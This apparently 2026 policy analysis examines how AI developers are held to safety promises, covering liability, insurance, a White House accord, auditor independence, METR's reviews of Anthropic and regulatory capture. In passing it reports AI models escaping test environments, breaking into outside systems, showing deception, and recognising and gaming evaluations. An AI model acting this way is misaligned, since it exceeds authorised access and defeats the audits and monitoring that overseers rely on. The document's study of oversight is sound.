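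Victims of a safety failure can't claim a fixed sum in damages. They usually have to prove what they lost and that the company's carelessness caused it. A hacked company can calculate its repair bill, but nobody can sue over a disaster that nearly happened. A large enough disaster could also bankrupt the developer, leaving victims unpaid and the developer undeterred by further damages. Liability therefore discourages moderate, provable harms better than the catastrophes that SB 53 was meant to prevent.

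State safety laws may help victims indirectly. If a company publishes a safety framework and ignores it, a person it harms can cite the framework as evidence that the company knew what precautions to take. The cost of breaking SB 53 would then include damages in later lawsuits. Lawyers will see this risk and advise companies to promise less in their frameworks.

Investors can add pressure, especially once a company's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's now do. American securities law lets shareholders sue a company that misled them about a serious risk, so a false statement about safety can be expensive even if no user was hurt. But investors also want growth. They may punish a company for hiding a dangerous test result and still complain if it delays a profitable model, so their lawsuits are more likely to make companies honest about risks than to make them cautious.

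Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents because they pay for them. In principle, an insurer could inspect a developer's safeguards, charge more for weak ones and refuse to cover a reckless company. This would be peer enforcement by a firm that has no stake in the developer's growth and a stronger incentive than most regulators to act on warning signs.

Insurers have been more inclined to avoid AI risks than to cover them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Insurers can price car accidents using records of millions of them, but they have few records of escaped AI agents. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million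 for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic was paying authors to settle their copyright lawsuit.

With so little cover, a developer bears most of its own losses and has little reason to accept an insurer's conditions. A law could require frontier developers to carry several billion dollars of liability insurance. Insurers would then have enough at stake to inspect test networks, and a developer that no insurer would cover could not operate legally. But insurers might refuse to offer that much cover at any price. The government would then have to share the risk or accept that the requirement amounted to a ban.

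## Do voluntary promises and paid auditors bind AI companies?

In September 2026 six AI companies promised President Trump that outside auditors would check their safety controls. No law requires these audits, and each company may choose and pay its own auditor. Similar arrangements have failed badly in other industries. In the best experiment on the subject, auditors became far more honest once someone other than the companies they audited assigned them, paid them and checked their work.

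### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

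Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on its text. Google is therefore the only large cloud provider that signed, and its promises cover the models it trains and deploys, not what its cloud customers do.

The four commitments below come from *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some with the administration on 3 December, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

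| Commitment | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that prevent them from hacking outside systems | Timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team is independent of the people building the models |
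| An external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and what the auditor may see |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three | The companies "will aim" for a first review by 31 January 2027 | What the committee must do about a bad report |

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, a company could meet the accord's auditing deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no date by which the auditor must finish. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

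Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep the auditing promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would profit from strict accreditation rules, but she is right about this gap in the accord.

### What could make the promises bind?

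Government contracts give the administration some influence. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Officials could make a proper audit a condition of such contracts, and a contractor that lied about it could owe three times the government's losses under fraud law. But the Pentagon has so far used its buying power to punish Anthropic for limiting military use of its models, which gives companies little encouragement to insist on safeguards.

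The administration could also threaten a signatory with an export order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June. The threat might work against a company that hired no auditor. A company with a lenient auditor would be harder to punish, because it could say it had done everything the accord required.

Rival developers have a motive to hold each other to the accord, since a company that spends heavily on controls falls behind one that does not. But they cannot see what happens inside each other's laboratories. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed that their models got out of test environments, so a company that accuses another would draw attention to its own record. Nvidia could refuse to sell chips to an offender, but the accord does not call for this, and Nvidia would lose the sale.

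Customers may be better placed than rivals to hold AI developers to their promises, as the well-run factories were in Khan and Roy's Bangladeshi study. Microsoft and Amazon resell other companies' models and could demand a full audit report before offering a new model. A bank or hospital could do the same, but it would need to know what the auditor examined and what the developer kept out of the audit.

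A company that breaks a public promise also risks a claim that it misled the public, like California's against OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission normally brings such cases for the federal government, but Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The states would probably have to take the lead.

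### How well have companies kept their promises?

AI companies made an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House, starting in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the public evidence that they had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security without disclosing it, but outsiders could not have distinguished them from companies that had done nothing.

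Anthropic made a more demanding promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

His reasoning may well be correct, but it applied equally in 2023, when the promise helped give Anthropic its reputation for caution. A unilateral pause hurts the company that makes it and helps its rivals, so the company is more tempted to withdraw its promise as a pause becomes more likely. Nobody else could force Anthropic to keep the promise. The company has since accepted short delays, such as the 14-day wait before using a new model internally, which suggests that a company can keep a voluntary promise if doing so does it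 little harm.

OpenAI went further in late September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

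No official ordered OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so internal tests can stop a release. It is less clear whether the company's promises were the reason. California was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack at the time, and releasing a more deceptive model could have hurt its defence. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed their staff's safety concerns well before the summer's attacks (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

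### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has had more access to Anthropic than most outsiders get to any AI company. In October 2026 it published a review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

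Jurkovic and colleagues thought it most likely that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. This safety is fragile, since Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

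METR saw much more for its next review, in November, which covered the risk that AI takes over AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic both sets these thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two of the thresholds since the previous edition.

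Anthropic gave METR greater access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, so readers know which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot check.

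The terms on which METR evaluates Anthropic have improved quickly. For its September review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten working days of access to the model, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and let the company edit the text (METR, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that in October six METR evaluators moved into Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and that the company gave up its veto over their conclusions.

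Preparing for an outside check has already led Anthropic to find an incident that its own search had missed. In July, the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

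Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, as METR discloses, and share a building with some of those companies' employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The criticism that METR lacks power seems stronger than the criticism of its honesty, because METR has published findings that embarrass Anthropic.

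### Does competition law forbid a joint slowdown?

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause would no longer apply if all the leading developers agreed to pause together. But such an agreement could be illegal, because American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, which leaves customers paying more or getting less. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, individuals can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

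Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. White House approval does not protect companies either, because only Congress can grant an exemption. In 1940 the court held oil companies liable for propping up prices, although they said that federal officials had known of the scheme and encouraged it.

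On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because the plaintiffs must prove that the companies actually made an agreement. Even so, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from meeting their counterparts at rival companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to hold safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

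Altman is probably right about most safety work. Companies can share test methods or warn each other about a dangerous flaw without limiting what anyone sells. A joint cap on training compute or an agreed release date would be much riskier. The fear also gives a company that would rather not slow down an excuse not to.

Competition law can stop companies from agreeing to do no more than the minimum. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI companies that set safety standards together could likewise agree on standards they can easily meet. But officials can also misuse competition law. In 2019 the US Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. It dropped the case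 five months later.

Companies have lawful ways to adopt joint limits. A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though the answer does not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has formally approved and supervises. Officials used this procedure for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. A statute that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the antitrust problem altogether, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

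### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Until the experiment, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, usually a private consultancy. Factories shopped around, and auditors often charged less than it cost to take the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial in 473 factories. They randomly chose about half to join a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

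- A random draw decided which auditor visited which factory.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had proved accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Many auditors had written down numbers slightly below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the rules. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their character.

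Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. The drop was modest, but the researchers had changed nothing about the factories or the law. The factories presumably expected the regulator to act on an honest report, since it could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. In a related trial by the same researchers, roughly doubling official inspections did little to reduce average emissions. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

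A small calculation shows why the changes worked. Let *V* be the future business that an auditor loses by reporting a violation, *q* the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and *L* what the auditor loses if that happens. An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly when

*q* × *L* > *V*.

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $50 million from a client over several years and would lose $200 million if exposed. The auditor then comes out ahead financially by being honest only if the chance of exposure is above one in four. Assigning auditors at random brings the expected earnings from pleasing a client close to zero, because a displeased client can neither dismiss the auditor nor rehire a friendly one. Repeat measurements raise the chance of exposure, and a bonus for accuracy increases the auditor's loss if exposed. The trial tested all these changes together, so its results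 don't separate their effects.

### Boeing and Volkswagen

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when the inspector works for the company being inspected. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that automatically pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to FAA engineers. From 2009, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers, while a few dozen FAA officials oversaw about 1,500 of them. According to a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee, 39 per cent of respondents to a 2016 company survey said they had experienced undue pressure.

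The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the information didn't reach the agency. Boeing later lost over $20 billion, so it had a strong long-term interest in safety, but that did not relieve the pressure on managers to finish the aircraft on time. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA the power to approve the employees who represent it and introduced penalties for interfering with them.

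Volkswagen exploited a weakness in the emissions test itself. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised laboratory test conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 11 million cars with this software before the deception became public in 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

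AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so they may game the tests even if nobody at the company intends any deception. Training rewards models for doing well on tests of good behaviour, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether it has simply taught them to game those tests. Even an honest auditor with a perfect record could therefore pass a dangerous model. To check how models behave in real use, an auditor needs the company's internal logs.

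### Would the accord's auditors be honest?

The comparison below sets the accord beside the Gujarat trial and Boeing's arrangement at the time of the 737 MAX.

| | Gujarat trial | Boeing | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | A random draw | Boeing | The AI company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | Boeing | Left open, normally the AI company |
| Who checks the auditor? | Independent engineers | A small FAA office | Nobody |
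| What is the standard? | Legal limits on each pollutant | Federal safety rules | None yet |
| Who acts on a bad result? | A regulator that can close the factory | The FAA, if it finds out | The AI company's own board |

The accord's auditors look more like Boeing's employees than like Gujarat's reformed auditors. Unlike Boeing's employees, an outside firm has other clients and a reputation to protect, but the auditors who falsified readings in Gujarat were also outside firms.

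Anthropic's two main evaluators face different pressures. METR was not paid for its September review, but it depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, and the two also have a joint business group that helps large companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence among its requirements for an evaluator, and it's hard to see how Accenture fully meets that requirement.

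Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. It would prefer evaluators to be funded from a common pool or by the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). If each of the six signatories paid in about $200 million a year, the amount Anthropic plans to spend, the pool would receive $1.2 billion a year, over six times the budget of the agency that enforces export controls. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could assign evaluators by lot and have a second team repeat a sample of each audit. Companies would probably resist this arrangement less than a limit on releases, because their contributions would be tiny compared with what they spend on compute.

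A random draw would still need several competent evaluators, and few organisations can assess a frontier model. Evaluators also need something definite to measure. An auditor in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit, but Cotra notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Repeating an audit would show whether the first team had reported its results accurately, but not whether it had run the right tests.

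Even an honest audit under the accord would go to the company's board, which could read that a model was dangerous and release it anyway. The accord does not require the company to publish the findings or send them to the government. Adding that requirement would let customers, insurers and attorneys general pressure the company if its board did nothing.

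## When does industry support for a rule turn into control of it?

Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord that Meta is now supposed to obey. Officials who regulate complicated industries often accept this kind of help, because companies know things that officials don't, and a company that helped write a rule has less reason to fight it. But the same company can remove whatever would hurt it, or add a requirement that hurts only its competitors. AI companies have probably helped weaken several safety rules. There is much less evidence that they control the regulators, and their election spending in 2026 went badly.

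### What counts as capture?

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries usually seek out regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his conclusion that an industry's regulation is normally "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Suppose a rule moves $1 billion a year from 250 million consumers to five companies. Each company gains $200 million and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while each consumer loses $4 and probably never hears of it. Politicians need money and votes, and the companies can help with both. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use it to keep out new competitors.

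According to *Law Proofing the Future*, capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know far more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions hold for frontier AI, which makes capture likely but doesn't show that it has happened.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the Harvard scholars who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought their colleagues diagnosed capture far too easily, often because an industry liked a rule. Under their stricter test, the accuser must say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this and did enough to plausibly cause it. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off without the rule, and weak if the rule still does some good, but less than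 it should.

The public interest is the hardest part to define for AI, because people who expect cures for diseases and people who expect a catastrophe want different rules. A practical substitute is to compare a rule with its earlier drafts or with its sponsors' stated purpose.

### Five routes and the evidence for each

| Route | How it can bend a rule | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A company writes or edits the text | Successive drafts in which a change matches the company's request and has no good independent reason |
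| Expertise | Officials rely on the company's tests and data | Independent measurements that contradict the company's, which officials went on using |
| Staff moves | Officials come from the industry or hope to work there | More lenient decisions by officials who move than by colleagues who stay |
| Campaign money | Companies reward allies and punish opponents | Legislators who change position after the money arrives, while similar legislators don't |
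| Delay | The industry grows stronger, or a friendlier government takes office | Deadlines that slip at the industry's request, with nothing useful done in the extra time |

Specialists tend to worry less about campaign money, which gets the most attention, than about less visible forms of industry influence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described direct advocacy and ten described influence over academic research. The experts feared missing or weak regulation more than overly strict regulation. Their opinions help show where to look for industry influence, but don't measure how much there is.

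Industry influence through drafting would be the easiest kind to check if governments published the drafts. For example, Chinese buyers' edits to the draft conditions for H200 sales gave the US government a nearly perfect record of who wanted what. Anyone with access to that record could compare it with the final conditions.

It is easy to find people who have moved between government and industry, but hard to judge how those moves affect rules. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI developer Mistral. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. O's contacts may have influenced France's position, but France also had an obvious national interest in its only leading AI company, and Germany and Italy took the same position without his help. The binding rules survived,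 although developers of open-weight models won some exemptions.

AI companies could still gain control of oversight if governments handed it to private firms. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators to compete for AI companies' business, but it concedes that these regulators might collude with their customers to cheat on the government's goals.

### What a count of news stories can tell

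*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to map industry influence on AI rules. It lists 27 mechanisms of influence in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology and sponsoring conferences. With this list, the researchers then read 100 news articles and recorded each mechanism they found. Twenty-five articles came from a collection they had built up while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

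The articles contained 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or contentious readings of existing law. About half of the articles also contained an argument for the companies' position, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They agreed after discussion, but the low initial agreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection and in 3 per cent of the Reuters stories.

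The list is also much wider than Carpenter and Moss's definition. For example, it includes ignoring copyright law, which is evading a rule rather than controlling it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. Their count is good evidence that companies try many kinds of influence, but not of how often they succeed.

Lobbying totals are also a limited measure of influence. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 figure, while Meta spent over $24 million across all its interests. In Brussels, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year, a third more than two years earlier. These sums are tiny for such companies, and they leave out direct contact, such as a phone call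 between a president and a chief executive, which costs nothing and may be the most valuable kind of access.

### What did the election money buy?

AI companies and their investors spent $79 million across 68 seats in the 2026 congressional elections, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on a campaign but may not coordinate with the candidate.

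Two rival networks dominated, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network on condition that none of it went towards elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First.

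The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's frontier safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without electing an opponent of the law.

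The networks were more cautious afterwards. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 per cent of their spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most they spent on one of these races was between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on who counted, to support the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

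The networks can still advertise a high win rate, because they spread money across safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and the model for the AI groups. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, so its 92 per cent success rate mostly reflected its choice of safe seats.

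A candidate who would have won anyway may still feel grateful for the money, and a legislator who watched the attack on Bores may decide to leave AI alone. White thinks that much of the crypto committees' leverage comes from this kind of fear, which their defeats should reduce. Nobody can count the bills that frightened legislators never wrote, so the election results don't rule out influence. They do show that the AI industry could not get the Congress it wanted just by spending money, in part because parts of the industry spent against each other.

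### Did one senator block a safety bill?

In late September 2026, a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would reportedly have made safety reviews compulsory failed in the Senate. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) confirms that a Republican objection blocked it. Some reports overstated the objection's effect by treating it as one senator's defeat of AI regulation.

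The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, without the usual debate and vote, but any one senator can object and force the bill through the slower process. Two weeks earlier, Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana had run into the same obstacle when he sought unanimous consent for an AI "kill switch" bill and failed to get it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

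Warner's bill would probably have struggled even without the objection. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the election. The objection is therefore weak evidence of capture. Stronger evidence would be a bill that a majority of senators openly supported but that Senate leaders refused to schedule after companies had lobbied them.

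Even an innocent delay can help the industry. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2024) describes regulation of a new technology as a race between officials, who need time to learn what harm it does, and the industry, which uses that time to gain money, employees and allies. By the time officials know what to do, the industry may be too strong to regulate. But Callander also counts public sympathy as a source of political power, and in 2026 the AI industry appears to have lost sympathy while it gained money.

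### Who shaped the EU's Code of Practice?

The EU's Code of Practice is a better test of industry influence on drafting, because the EU published three drafts before the final version in July 2025. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the writing, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, though not on equal terms. The AI Act lets the AI Office invite developers to participate in drawing up a code, while campaigners and academics may "support the process". Developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access.

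The text did become weaker in at least one respect, because the third draft moved several risks to fundamental rights, including large-scale discrimination, to a list that developers did not have to consider. Birhane and colleagues cite this as an example of dilution at each stage of a process in which industry took part. The final code requires developers always to assess four risks, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks, and fundamental rights are among the things to consider when they do.

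This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Weak capture on fundamental rights is plausible, because the drafts show a shift and the companies had asked for a shorter and simpler code. But the AI Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the most capable models, and far less capable software can also discriminate, so the experts could have narrowed the list for that reason alone. Strong capture of the whole code is not plausible. The safety chapter kept a duty to use outside evaluators, with exceptions, and Meta refused to sign the code because it thought the text went beyond the law.

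### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Critics, including Marc Andreessen, suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep out competitors. They drew on the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. In the critics' version, researchers who fear a catastrophe make the moral case for regulation and the leading companies profit from it.

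The suspicion makes economic sense. If testing, paperwork and lawyers cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 20 per cent for one with sales of $100 million. The standards themselves can also hold newcomers back. Callander expects the first companies in a market to be the first to enter politics, where they will lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. A newcomer with a different and perhaps safer design would then have to copy the leaders or fail the test.

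An AI safety agency could also end up serving other industries by protecting their jobs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all have reason to fear AI, and that a powerful central regulator would give them somewhere to take their complaints.

The laws now in force mostly spare newcomers. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed its compute threshold and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up below those limits gains a small advantage because its largest competitors have to write reports and it does not. The leading companies also fought much of this legislation, which suggests they did not design it to serve themselves.

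The critics' argument would be stronger against a licensing system such as the MONITOR Act's. It will also grow stronger over time against rules with fixed compute thresholds and no revenue limit. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, and much smaller companies will need the same legal help to comply.

### Does industry money prevent rules altogether?

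The AI Now Institute, a research group highly critical of the technology industry, makes the opposite accusation. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the largest developers. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then gave it qualified support after it was amended. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned that it would hurt innovation, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the AI Now Institute, a later Californian bill would have let developers certify their own models as safe and use that certification as a defence in court.

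The fines are probably the best evidence that industry opposition changed a law. California and New York both cut their proposed maximum fines by 90 per cent, which left them too small to serve the bills' purpose of making powerful companies take safety seriously. The industry wanted these cuts, but lobbying may not have caused all of the change, since New York's governor also wanted to match California.

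But companies did not stop states from passing rules. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after his veto, New York and Illinois followed, and the Senate refused to ban state AI laws. Lobbying is only one explanation for Congress's failure to act. Many officials sincerely fear losing to China, the two parties disagree about what a federal law should override, and Congress passes few major laws on any subject. It is also hard to blame federal inaction on industry money alone, since that money failed to stop the states.

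A company may be accused of fighting a rule and of trying to control it, and both accusations may be right at different stages. It can oppose the rule while it has a chance of stopping it, then try to write the rule once it expects to lose. Its late support still brings information and lowers resistance to the rule, so the terms of that support matter more than the change of position.

### The airline board that admitted nobody

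In 1938, with airlines losing money, Congress created what became the Civil Aeronautics Board to decide which airlines could fly which routes and at what fares. The airlines had lobbied for the law, which gave those already operating a permanent right to their routes. Anyone else had to prove that the public needed another airline, at hearings where the existing ones could object.

The board admitted no new major airlines in the next 40 years. It received 79 applications between 1950 and 1974 and granted none. Smaller local and charter companies got permission to fly, but mergers reduced the original 16 major airlines to about ten.

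The board did not regulate flights within California, because they never crossed a state line. In the mid-1970s, a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost less than half as much as a regulated flight of similar length from Boston to Washington. The case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the policy was consistent, the industry argued for it, and the comparison with California shows what passengers lost. The airlines did not keep all of the gain. They could not compete on price, so they competed by offering better meals and more frequent flights, and often flew with about half of their seats empty.

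Congress ended the system in 1978. Most of the major airlines opposed the change, but United, the largest, supported it. New airlines entered, but they still had to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration, which had regulated safety separately since 1958, and fatal accidents kept becoming rarer. A strict safety test therefore doesn't require a closed market. The harmful part of the old system was its test of whether the public needed another airline. A licensing law for AI could omit that test and deny existing developers any right to object to a newcomer's application.

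### Why DuPont backed limits on its own product

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, spent the next decade arguing that the evidence was too weak for broad limits. In the early 1980s it cut back research on substitutes because they would cost several times as much and nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal.

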